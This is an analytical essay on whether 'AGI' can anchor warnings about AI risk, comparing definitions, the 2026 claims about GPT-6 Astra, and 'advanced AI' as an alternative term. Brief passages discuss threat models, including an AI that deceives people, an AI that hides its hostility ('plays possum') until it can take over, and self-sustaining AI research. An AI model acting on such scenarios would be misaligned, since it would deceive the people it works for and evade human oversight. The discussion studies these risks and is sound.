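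Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made a harsher criticism in a 2024 paper, *The TESCREAL bundle*. Its abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces in part, contrasts AGI with systems built for a specific application. Engineers can test a program that reads chest X-rays because they know which images it will receive and what a correct answer looks like. Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can test an undefined system for safety in this way. According to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, they also argue that testers can't say what the standard operating conditions are for a system advertised as able to act in any environment. Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper, also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, reports that Gebru and Torres want developers to build well-defined systems with a limited scope instead.

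Gebru and Torres then ask why so many people pursue AGI without questioning it. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, introduces the paper with the same question. They trace much of the motivation to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition, through a group of movements that includes transhumanism and effective altruism. If they are right about the history, it is a reason to distrust some people's picture of a better future, but it is weak evidence about whether AGI would be dangerous, because the builders' motives don't determine whether a machine is safe.

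Their argument about testing is different because it gives a reason to fear AGI. Nobody can show that such a system is safe if it can't be tested. People who warn of catastrophe could use this argument unchanged, although many of them belong to the movements that Gebru and Torres criticise. Gebru and Torres also had to name AGI to challenge the companies pursuing it, and Maas defends using the word for that purpose.

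### Marketing and double meanings

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the power of large technology companies, regards AGI largely as a sales pitch. It says OpenAI and other companies adopted the term in the 2010s as shorthand for a machine that would rival and then surpass human intelligence, and later made it central to their marketing. In its view, continually promising that AGI is near encourages investors to keep paying for computing power. It also makes the faults of current models seem less important, because companies can say that AGI won't have them.

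The institute contrasts the companies' confidence with a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, published in March 2025, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is some evidence that the companies were exaggerating at the time, but the respondents had not seen the models of 2026. The institute also gives an example of AGI overriding other concerns. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, dismissed the climate costs of AI, arguing that people are not organised to solve climate change anyway. On this reasoning, the world should build more data centres and leave the problem to AGI.

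*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) explains how this kind of selling can work through language. Polysemy means that one word has several related meanings, which is normal and usually harmless. It becomes strategic when a speaker benefits from some listeners hearing a popular meaning but can fall back on a narrow technical one. The paper calls this "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslight".

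One of their examples is the word "agent". A company announces that its product is an agent, and customers imagine something with intentions and initiative. If a critic objects that the product has neither, the company can reply that an agent is only a program that generates text, uses software tools and repeats the process until it meets a stopping condition. The company benefits from the first meaning but has to defend only the second. LaCroix and colleagues do not assume that anyone planned this. They argue that researchers are responsible for misunderstandings they can foresee, even if they add scare quotes or footnotes.

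They list "general intelligence" among the terms that work this way, but they mainly discuss belief in AGI as a consequence of such terms. They argue that people who have learned to think of programs as reasoning agents are more likely to believe both hopeful and frightening stories about AGI and superintelligence. The term AGI could also carry a double meaning. For example, an executive might use it to promise investors a machine mind that will cure cancer but, when asked for evidence, point to a system's good score on an exam.

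LaCroix and colleagues go further and claim that hype and panic both serve the accumulation of capital. Their paper is a philosophical analysis, and they do not measure what audiences infer from these words or trace any investment to them. The claim also fits some speakers badly, since an academic who warns about AGI may have nothing to sell. Plainer language would not remove the danger either. LaCroix and colleagues suggest describing an agent as a model in a control loop with memory and tools, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face would have done the same harm under that description.

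Companies' use of "AGI" in marketing can also be a reason to name it as a danger. If a factory advertises the most powerful explosive on the market, its neighbours should worry if the advertisement is true and complain about it if it is false, and they can't do either without mentioning the explosive. The marketing objection does justify care in repeating a company's claims, for example by writing "OpenAI says it is building AGI" rather than "OpenAI is building AGI", which endorses the claim.

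### Inevitability and the race to AGI

Klotz (2026) observes in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that public discussion increasingly treats the arrival of AGI as a question of "when" rather than "if". The AI Now Institute thinks companies benefit from this. If one company doesn't build AGI, the reasoning goes, another will, so no company gains by stopping and governments have an excuse to do nothing. Maas similarly worries that people who take AGI for granted may discuss how to cope with it and forget to ask whether anyone should build it, or whether a different kind of AI would be better.

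Research fields sometimes commit to the wrong approach. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recall that researchers spent decades neglecting deep learning, the method behind today's language models, for reasons that proved misguided. Meanwhile, industry invested heavily in expert systems, which follow explicit rules. Anyone who then called expert systems the inevitable future of AI would have been wrong, and would have slightly worsened the neglect of deep learning.

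However, the word "AGI" doesn't have to imply inevitability. "When AGI arrives, we must be ready" implies that it will come whatever people do, while "No company should build AGI without public consent" implies that building it is a choice. The accountability argument relies on the second kind of sentence, and the objection applies mainly to the first. It applies most to warnings that predict a date, because readers easily mistake a forecast of what companies will do for a claim that nobody can stop them.

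Maas suggests reducing the problem by using terms for systems that already exist, such as "general-purpose AI", without assuming any limit on how capable those systems may become. However, these terms do not refer directly to what several companies say they want to build.

A related objection is that naming AGI encourages a race, because AGI is a threshold and so gives competitors a finishing line. The AI Now Institute says that the US government, under both Biden and Trump, used investment, executive authority and a lack of regulation to push American companies ahead in the race to AGI. It argues that warnings can make matters worse, because a government told that AGI could destroy the world may conclude that China must not get it first. The institute sees this thinking behind increasingly aggressive export controls.

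One of the institute's own examples weakens the case against the term "AGI". In the 1980s, before the term was popular, the Reagan administration started the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly from fear that Japan would dominate AI, and spent a billion dollars on it. Rivalry between states can evidently drive spending on AI without the term, and the institute offers no evidence of how much the term adds.

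The effect of a warning also depends heavily on its content. Governments have a reason to hurry if they are told that AGI will make its owner supremely powerful. If they are told that no owner could control AGI, rival governments have a reason to agree on limits, because winning the race would be as bad as losing it. Many warnings include both claims, so each government can act on the one it prefers.

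### The association with science fiction

"AGI" can sound like something from a film, and this may do harm in two opposite ways. Some people dismiss the subject. Maas points out that policymakers who perceive a technology as far off or speculative may delay action, even when the perception is wrong. Others may believe too readily. LaCroix and colleagues argue that because machines so often turn against their makers in science fiction, popular audiences are particularly susceptible to similar claims about AGI.

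*Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a 2022 interview study, reports experts' views on the second problem. Most of those interviewed thought that the dominant stories about AI came from science fiction, not from the state of the technology. One interviewee, from the arts and humanities, said that the vivid stories in books by Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark make AGI easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean AGI poses the greatest risk.

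A scenario's vividness is poor evidence of danger, but it isn't evidence of safety either. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues from risk management that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. By this standard, a critic can't dismiss a warning about human extinction because it sounds like science fiction, and would have to show that the probability is extremely low. People who give the warning still have to show that the probability isn't negligible, and a familiar story can make it easy to miss that they haven't.

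### Distraction from present harms

The distraction objection is that talk of AGI draws attention away from the harm AI already does, such as spreading misinformation or reproducing bias in decisions about people. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Hanna, in *The Myth of AGI*, advises anyone who hears about the promise or threat of AGI to ask which social or political problems the speaker wants to cover up.

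*Big Bang, Low Bar* responds by asking why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. People clearly can, but the objection is a claim about what they do, so it needs evidence.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides that claim into steps. For example, talk of existential risk supposedly increases hype and investment, which then distract people from present harms. One can then ask whether the increase happened, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it draws attention away from present harms. The paper's simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and faster development then led more people to worry about existential risk. It concedes, however, that technology executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could well distract from present harms.

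Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments in 2024. There were a total of 10,800 participants, 1,500 from the United Kingdom and the rest from the United States. Some read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. In the first study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they instead rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter, and in the third they rated all three.

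The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk. On a five-point scale, they raised the rating of AI's capability to cause such harm by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The capability rating for immediate harms also rose in the first study, by 0.18 points, when it should have fallen if attention to one danger pushed out the other. The rise in the third study was smaller and could easily be chance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the many hypotheses they were testing.

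One result did point towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the correction, this difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the larger third study found no such drop. Its participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

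This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, in which reading about extinction makes a person care less about bias or job losses. But the experiment measured how a few headlines affected answers given soon afterwards, not the effect of years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, adds that the result doesn't show what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. A person can rate two dangers as equally serious, but a regulator has to divide its inspectors between them. The AI Now Institute's complaint is about governments, so an experiment on individuals can't settle it.

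Hoes and Gilardi also varied the kind of risk, not the name of the technology, so their results can't show whether "AGI" distracts people more than "advanced AI". There is little reason to expect a large difference, because the objection is mostly to the subject rather than the term. If a newspaper replaced "AGI" with "advanced AI" in a front-page story about human extinction, the page would have no more room for a story about biased hiring software.

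## Can AGI be defined well enough to anchor a claim about risk?

A definition of AGI must meet two conditions to support a warning about risk. People who apply it to the same system should reach the same answer, and the systems that qualify should be the ones that are dangerous for the reasons the warning gives. Researchers have made progress on the first condition, but few of them were trying to meet the second, so even a good test of AGI may not reliably identify dangerous systems.

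### How the main definitions measure AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. To apply this definition, a tester would have to choose the occupations, decide how good the work must be, and set limits on supervision, time and cost. The charter leaves these boundaries open, as Aguilera Briones (2026) notes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. Forecasters often use a stricter version, under which AI must be able to automate more than 90% of the jobs that existed in 2025, whether or not employers use it. This ability is hard to demonstrate for jobs that nobody has given to AI.

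Paid work is also an odd measure of danger. A system that learned to design a pandemic would be barely closer to AGI under the charter's definition, because few people are paid to do that.

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" separates how well a system performs from how many things it can do. Its performance levels, from lowest to highest, are emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman, and they correspond to percentiles of human performance. Each level can apply to a narrow system or a general one, so a chess program can be superhuman without being an AGI. Aguilera Briones reports that the framework classified leading language models as "Emerging AGI". No released system had reached "Competent AGI", the level closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

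The framework grades autonomy separately from skill, so a writer can warn about "a general system at expert level that acts without supervision" and readers will know which part of the claim is about skill and which is about independence. It describes what good tests would look like but doesn't supply them, so two testers could still place the same model at different levels.

The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns to do things it wasn't prepared for, rather than how well it performs. By this definition, a person who plays chess well after fifty games has shown more intelligence than one who needed fifty thousand, even if they now play equally well. His ARC-AGI tests use puzzles that people find easy and that a program can't easily solve from memory. The best entry in a 2025 competition solved 24% of the private puzzles in the second version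 of the test. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the tests, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

Of these definitions, Chollet's best fits the argument that a takeover would need general abilities, since an AI facing opposition would have to adapt to new situations. It is much less relevant to misuse, because an attacker who wants the recipe for a known poison doesn't need a system that learns quickly.

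### The psychometric score

The most detailed proposal comes from psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from over a century of test results. The list has ten domains, and each contributes up to ten percentage points:

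AGI score = s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀, where each domain score s lies between 0% and 10%

A system that scores 100% is an AGI. The paper gives these results for two of OpenAI's models:

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
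| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) quotes 58% for GPT-5, possibly from a different version of the paper. Either way, the total roughly doubled in two years, while both models scored zero in the domain of long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience.

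This definition does the first job fairly well. The domains come from a theory that predates the dispute about AGI, so a company can't claim success by choosing the tasks its model happens to be good at. Anyone can run the tests by hand. But tests designed for people may not measure the same thing in machines. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so a good result on one test is some evidence about the rest. That inference can fail badly for AI. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories.

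The score was never meant to do the second job. Hendrycks and colleagues say that it covers abilities common among educated people, not specialist know-how or physical skills, and that it doesn't directly predict automation. Two invented systems with the same total show how little it reveals about danger:

| Domain | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 10% | 8% |
| Reading and writing | 10% | 8% |
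| Mathematics | 2% | 8% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 10% |
| Working memory | 6% | 8% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 10% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 6% | 8% |
| Visual processing | 10% | 0% |
| Auditory processing | 10% | 0% |
| Speed | 6% | 0% |
| **Total** | **60%** | **60%** |

System A is excellent at transcribing meetings and describing photographs, but it can't plan, work out what people are thinking or remember anything from last week. A government might use it for surveillance, but it couldn't pursue a scheme of its own. System B can't see or hear and is slow at simple tasks, but it plans as well as an educated adult, understands what people believe and want, and learns from each failure. With an email account and a few months, it could deceive many people. Someone who knew only the total scores would think the two systems were equally close to AGI and might regulate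 them the same way.

Specialist skills make the problem worse. If a developer trained System A to match the best human hackers at finding software flaws, its total would still be 60%, because none of the ten domains tests for that skill.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, makes a related objection to the equal weights. A system that scored 90% on speed would earn nine points even if it couldn't retain anything between sessions, and Reynolds doubts that anyone should call such a system generally intelligent. Multiplying the domain scores instead of adding them would be a stricter test of generality, because a zero in any domain would make the result zero. But System A and System B would then both score zero, so the test still wouldn't tell them apart.

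The requirement of 100% creates another problem for warnings about risk. Auditory processing includes the ability to keep a musical beat, so a system that planned, persuaded and did research better than any human would not be an AGI under this definition if it lacked that ability. That may be reasonable in a description of the human mind, but precautions should not be delayed until a system scores 100%.

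### One claim under several definitions

Aguilera Briones built a procedure called DAF-AGI for comparing definitions, and tried it on a simplified version of a common claim: current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The paper sorts definitions into five families by what they measure, and adds a sixth position that rejects the idea of a single measure. The verdicts differed:

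| Family | What it measures | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Results on a chosen set of tasks | It can be, if people accept the tasks as broad enough |
| Economic | Ability to replace human workers | Undecided without evidence of broad replacement |
| Levels of capability | Performance and breadth, graded separately | No, the systems were only at "Emerging AGI" |
| Psychometric | The full range of human mental abilities | No, because of gaps such as long-term memory |
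| Learning efficiency | How well a system learns unfamiliar tasks | No, because of low scores on ARC-AGI |
| No single measure | Nothing | The position refuses to answer yes or no |

The claim gets much of its force from the phrase "well-educated adult". A performance definition requires a system to beat that adult only at the listed tasks, while the psychometric definition requires it to match the adult's whole range of abilities. A speaker can therefore use the phrase to suggest that a system meets the higher, psychometric standard when it meets only the performance one.

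The paper also rates each family on five criteria, including whether people could agree on the result of a test and whether the standard stays the same over time. No family received the top rating on all five. The psychometric and learning-efficiency families did best, with three top ratings each. The performance family, which is most favourable to claims that AGI is here, received none.

A single author chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did all the scoring, and acknowledges that nobody has tested whether other people would reach the same ratings. The paper also relies on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so its low ARC-AGI scores are out of date. The ratings therefore deserve limited weight. The main result requires less trust in the author, because readers can check that GPT-5 could win on a long list of tasks and still score 57%.

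Aguilera Briones wants a definition that could support a public ruling on whether AGI has arrived, and acknowledges that other purposes call for other standards. A definition meant to trigger protective action should apply early, before there is strong proof, even if that causes some false alarms. People who warn about AGI usually want this kind of definition. A looser definition may serve them better than a rigorous one, as long as it doesn't cause so many false alarms that people stop listening.

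### Has AGI already arrived?

In 2026, several prominent people said that AGI had already been achieved. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said so to the podcaster Lex Fridman in March, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* His standard was low. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he had in mind an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Around the same time, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he was "70 to 80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years.

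Brockman had gone further by 3 September, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes him as saying that people might look back on this model as the moment when AGI was created. Three days later, Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reports that Brockman shared the post and added that the AGI era was beginning, whether people dated it to "this model, the last one, or the next one". A threshold that any of three models might have crossed isn't very sharp. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists.

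The strongest evidence for these claims was Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's test. It consists of simple games with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to win. ARC Prize had earlier tested about 500 members of the public, and people can solve every game. ARC Prize ran Astra with two different harnesses, the software that presents each game to the model and sends back its moves. Because of this difference, Astra received two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%.

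ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it has chosen to write down. Astra scored 62.7% with this harness. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own model. These preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long histories so that it can build on earlier work. With them, Astra scored 99.9% and used fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of the levels. Memory made more difference than reasoning effort. As The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's features even when its reasoning setting was "none".

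Many reports compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison is misleading because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The Next Web admits it made the same mistake.

The 62.7% score is the fair one for comparing Astra with rival models, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions. The higher score is more relevant for judging danger, because criminals and companies have no reason to use a model without its best tools. Neither score measures danger directly, since a model that can win an unfamiliar game may not be able to break into a bank.

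ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI." When it launched the test, it had said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems outside a test. This caution is reasonable, but it means that passing the best-known test with "AGI" in its name does not settle whether a system is AGI.

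The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejected the claims outright. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published on the day of the launch, Marcus (2026) called the system impressive but said that nobody knew how robust its abilities were and that he expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. After Huang's post, he complained that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Fortune (2026) reports that he also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, since Nvidia supplied the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra. A financial incentive is a good reason to ask for the missing definition, though it doesn't make Huang's claim false.

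Marcus also has his own standard, which comes from a bet he made with the policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024 on whether AI would accomplish ten varied tasks. They treat success at eight or more as strong evidence of general intelligence, and by Marcus's count, Astra managed one or two. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester accuses him of moving the goalposts because he helped write *A Definition of AGI* but then judged Astra by the ten tasks, some of which, Forrester says, look more like superintelligence. The accusation is partly unfair, since the bet came before both the paper and Astra. But Forrester has a point that using two standards is confusing, because other people can't easily tell what would change Marcus's mind.

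In an earlier exchange, Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2026 that AGI was already here, citing success on the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that this redefines the term, which originally meant robust and flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. But Gubrud's 1997 definition already mentioned taking the place of human minds in industry and warfare, so measuring AGI by useful work is not new.

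Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that similar behaviour can come from different thinking. In one experiment, language models and people often gave news sources the same final ratings. But when the evidence was thin, people withheld judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently. This is a good reason not to infer human judgement from human-like answers, but it is less reassuring about risk. If a program shuts down a hospital's computers, the patients are no safer if it did so by "statistical approximation". The difference matters mainly because it makes the program's behaviour in new situations harder to predict.

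### What happens to a warning about AGI

Suppose a campaigner writes, "Governments must have safeguards in place before AGI." Three readers could agree about everything Astra can and can't do and still interpret this deadline differently. A reader who agrees with Huang will think it passed in 2026. She may demand emergency action, or she may see no catastrophe and conclude that the campaigner was wrong. A reader who agrees with Marcus will think there is still time, and one who expects AGI in the 2040s may set the warning aside.

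The first reader would be wrong to feel relieved. If AGI has arrived in the sense of a system that can make a popular app, that is no evidence for or against a warning about systems that can outwit governments. The campaigner invited the mistake by using one word for both. People who deny that AGI has arrived can make the opposite error and treat the denial as reassurance, although OpenAI had classed Astra as a critical cybersecurity risk whatever anyone called it.

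The reactions to Astra show that calling a system AGI does little to settle how to respond to it. On the same Sunday that Huang celebrated AGI and promised 400,000 more processors, OpenAI's chief scientist called for "extreme caution" and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). A loose definition also makes it easy for a company to defend conflicting claims. Aguilera Briones observes that a company can suggest to investors that AGI is arriving and to regulators that it is still far off.

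The campaigner could avoid most of this by saying what the system would be able to do. The warning could read, "Governments must have safeguards in place before anyone releases an AI that can learn most office jobs as quickly as a person and work unsupervised for weeks." That sentence is clumsy, and people could still argue about "most". But Huang's app-building agent clearly wouldn't qualify, and readers who disagree about what AGI means could still discuss whether the warning is right.

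### The search for a better word

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, came to regret the company's choice of term while he still worked there. He called "AGI" confusing "because it emphasizes generality above all else". His example was GPT-3, a 2020 language model. It was general, since it could attempt almost any text task, but people weren't comfortable calling it AGI because they also expected human-level competence, which isn't part of the name.

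According to The Decoder, Sutskever later made a different objection, that the success of pre-training (the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data) had created a false expectation that AI must be able to do everything immediately. He expects a superintelligence to develop by learning on the job instead. He contrasts AI with a teenager who learns to drive in about ten hours. Like Chollet, he cares more about how a system learns than about what it already knows, and a checklist of finished skills would not measure this.

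Some people who fear an AI takeover have looked for a word to replace "AGI". One of them argued in an online discussion that the term now covers both today's language models and something much more alarming, an AI that keeps learning, forms its own beliefs and goals, and understands its situation. On this view, people disagree about risk partly because those who are unworried picture a tool, while those who are worried picture something closer to a new intelligent species.

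The suggestions included "sapient AI", "parahuman AGI", "artificial individuals", "artificial open learning agent" and "superhuman entities". None has caught on, and the person who asked objected to most of them, for instance because "sapient" was too vague and "artificial individuals" would be shortened to "AI" again. Another participant proposed dropping the general label and listing each system's features, such as whether it acts without prompting or can change its own goals. The reply was that terms save people from having to spell everything out each time. Both points are fair, and a writer can satisfy both by listing the features once and then using any short name, including "AGI".

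### Other loose words that work

Defenders of "AGI" can reply that policy has never depended on perfect definitions. "The environment" can mean a rainforest, a river or the air in a kitchen. "Energy" has an exact meaning in physics, but an energy minister deals with petrol prices, power stations and home insulation. Governments still run environment ministries and adopt energy strategies, and hardly anyone proposes that they wait for agreement on exactly what "the environment" includes.

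Broad words like "environment" are useful because more exact terms supply the detail. A clean air law names a pollutant, sets a limit and specifies how inspectors should measure it, rather than just forbidding "harming the environment". "AGI" can likewise name a broad subject. "We study the risks of AGI" is as clear as "we study threats to the environment", and a research institute could describe its work in either way.

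The comparison fails when a claim depends on a date. "AGI" names a threshold, so people use it to say when a danger begins, when a promise falls due or when it is too late to act. "Environment" and "energy" don't name thresholds, so their vague boundaries do little harm in the name of a ministry. But a writer who says "we must act before AGI" is setting a deadline, and has to explain what would count as reaching AGI.

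## What is gained and lost by saying "advanced AI"?

"Advanced AI" is a plainer phrase than "AGI", and it doesn't imply a deadline that people can argue about. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a 2023 guide for people who talk to governments about extreme risks, recommends it as the default because it is neutral and free of jargon. The guide compares it with "frontier AI", "general-purpose AI", "AGI", "transformative AI" and "superintelligence", based on how well each term fits the systems a speaker has in mind and whether it puts the audience off. "AGI" and "superintelligence" remind many listeners of science fiction, and "transformative AI" needs explaining.

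The recommendation comes with the condition that users will generally have to say what they mean by "advanced". Two questions in the guide are what percentage of existing systems count as advanced and what percentage will in a few years.

This advice rests on one person's judgement and comments from a few colleagues, not on a test with officials. Two of those colleagues use the phrase in incompatible ways. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, uses "advanced AI" for systems significantly more sophisticated than today's. An anonymous commenter uses it for systems more advanced than nearly all others at the time. Garfinkel would therefore read "Governments should license advanced AI" as applying to nobody yet, while the commenter would read it as applying to today's leading companies.

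"Advanced" is slightly favorable, since people use it to praise cars and hospitals. But "advanced AI" is calmer than "powerful AI", the term Amodei uses in *The Adolescence of Technology* when warning that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power". According to the guide, "powerful" may sound more exciting or more frightening, so it could encourage a race as easily as it could build support for precautions.

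### Garfinkel's argument against a single threshold

Garfinkel mostly dislikes "AGI" because it sounds as if it means something specific, but he doesn't know what. He also thinks the term has unwanted associations. More generally, he worries about language that suggests there is one identifiable point at which the risk from AI becomes catastrophic. "Risks from AGI" suggests such a point, so he often prefers phrases like "risks from increasingly advanced AI systems".

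If no such point exists, the phrase "risks from AGI" can falsely reassure people about systems short of AGI and lead to disputes like the one over Astra. It also implies that every danger begins at the same time, although an AI might become good at hacking years before it became good at running a laboratory.

Garfinkel offers this as a preference about wording and doesn't try to prove that risk grows gradually. Whether it does depends on the risk.

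### When risk would rise gradually

Misuse is the risk most likely to rise gradually as AI improves. Would-be attackers differ in skill, money and patience, so each improvement in an AI's help enables a few more of them to carry out an attack. Any one attacker either can or can't manage it, but across thousands of people the total risk rises without a jump.

It may still go up very steeply. Suppose an attack has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and an AI has the same independent chance *p* of completing each one. The chance that the whole attack works is *p*¹⁰:

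| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

An improvement from 80% to 95% on each step might seem small to someone using the AI for a single step, but it raises the chance of a complete attack from about one in nine to three in five. Real attacks are messier, because some steps are harder than others and a person can often try again. The table shows no point where the danger begins, so Garfinkel's wording fits it. However, someone who hears that risk grows "as AI becomes more advanced" might expect a much gentler rise.

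### When a real threshold might exist

AI research could have a real threshold if it became self-sustaining, as in Good's intelligence explosion. AI systems already speed up the research that leads to their successors. Let *r* be the amount of further improvement that each unit of improvement produces in this way. One initial unit then leads to a total of:

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r), as long as r is less than 1

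If *r* is 0.5, the total is two units, and if *r* is 0.9, it is ten. Once *r* reaches 1, each round is at least as large as the one before, so the total has no limit and progress continues until something else stops it, such as a shortage of chips. Nuclear chain reactions and epidemics have the same kind of threshold. Two AI systems that differ only slightly could have enormously different consequences if they fall on opposite sides of it.

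How dangerous this would be depends partly on speed. If each round took ten years, people would have time to test every new system, but they might not if each round took a week. Anthropic raised this problem in a prospectus, made public in October 2026, for its planned stock-market listing. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes its warning that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that flaws could pass from one model to the next and be hard to detect, although AI can't yet improve itself in this full sense. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan to reach the threshold as well as a warning about it, because Anthropic claims it will otherwise lose to its rivals.

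Even so, this threshold differs from AGI. A specialised system could raise *r* above 1 by excelling at AI research, even if it failed at most other jobs. A system that matched people at everything might leave *r* below 1 if it cost more to run than a human researcher. So Garfinkel is right that "AGI" can direct attention to the wrong point, but "increasingly advanced AI" doesn't indicate that a crucial point might exist.

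A conflict between AI and people could have a threshold too. In an online discussion of how to describe these risks, one participant suggested that AIs that cause a civilisation problems may differ in kind from those that overthrow it. Another pointed out that a hostile AI might "play possum", avoiding smaller attacks until it could win outright. Observed harm would then stay near zero until it suddenly jumped. The threshold would depend on the strength of human defences as well as on the AI, so no fixed score could mark it. This is conjecture, though the review by Uuk and colleagues rated strategic deception as weakly plausible.

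A writer can allow for both possibilities by saying that risk grows as AI becomes more advanced and could grow much faster if AI research became self-sustaining.

### No boundary, and a reference that moves

The term "advanced AI" has no set boundary, as the disagreement between the guide's own commenters shows. Its defenders can reply that this vagueness is at least easy to see, since readers are likely to ask how advanced the AI is. With "AGI", they may assume that the answer is already settled.

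That reply works for a speech or the title of a research programme, but not for a rule that carries penalties. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* points out that courts in many jurisdictions give legal terms their ordinary meaning. A judge might therefore apply "advanced AI" to systems that the specialists who proposed the term didn't intend it to cover.

The phrase also comes to refer to different systems as AI improves. If a company had promised in 2023 to let outsiders test all its advanced AI, the promise would clearly have covered a model as capable as GPT-4. In 2026, the company could release an equally capable model without any outside tests and reasonably say that nobody considers it advanced any more.

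This movement is sometimes useful, because a general warning about advanced AI keeps applying to the newest systems, but the warning can also stop covering older systems that are still dangerous. A writer can prevent this by fixing a date, as in "systems more capable than any that existed in October 2026". But fixed lines also go out of date, and can end up covering new systems that are harmless. Maas describes how US export controls in the 1990s first defined a "high-performance computer" as one capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Computers improved so quickly that the government had to update the threshold six times within a decade.

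### Leaving out what is feared

"Advanced AI poses serious risks" could be a warning about unemployment, a pandemic or a machine takeover. Readers who fear different things can all agree with it, which may help a politician who wants a broad coalition. But critics have nothing to test, because the writer never has to defend a particular claim.

The phrase makes this omission easy but not inevitable, and "AGI poses serious risks" is just as empty. Writers can avoid it by saying what the system would do and whom it would harm. Anthropic does this in parts of its prospectus. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company lists malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure among the possible misuses of its models, and warns that AI could concentrate wealth and power.

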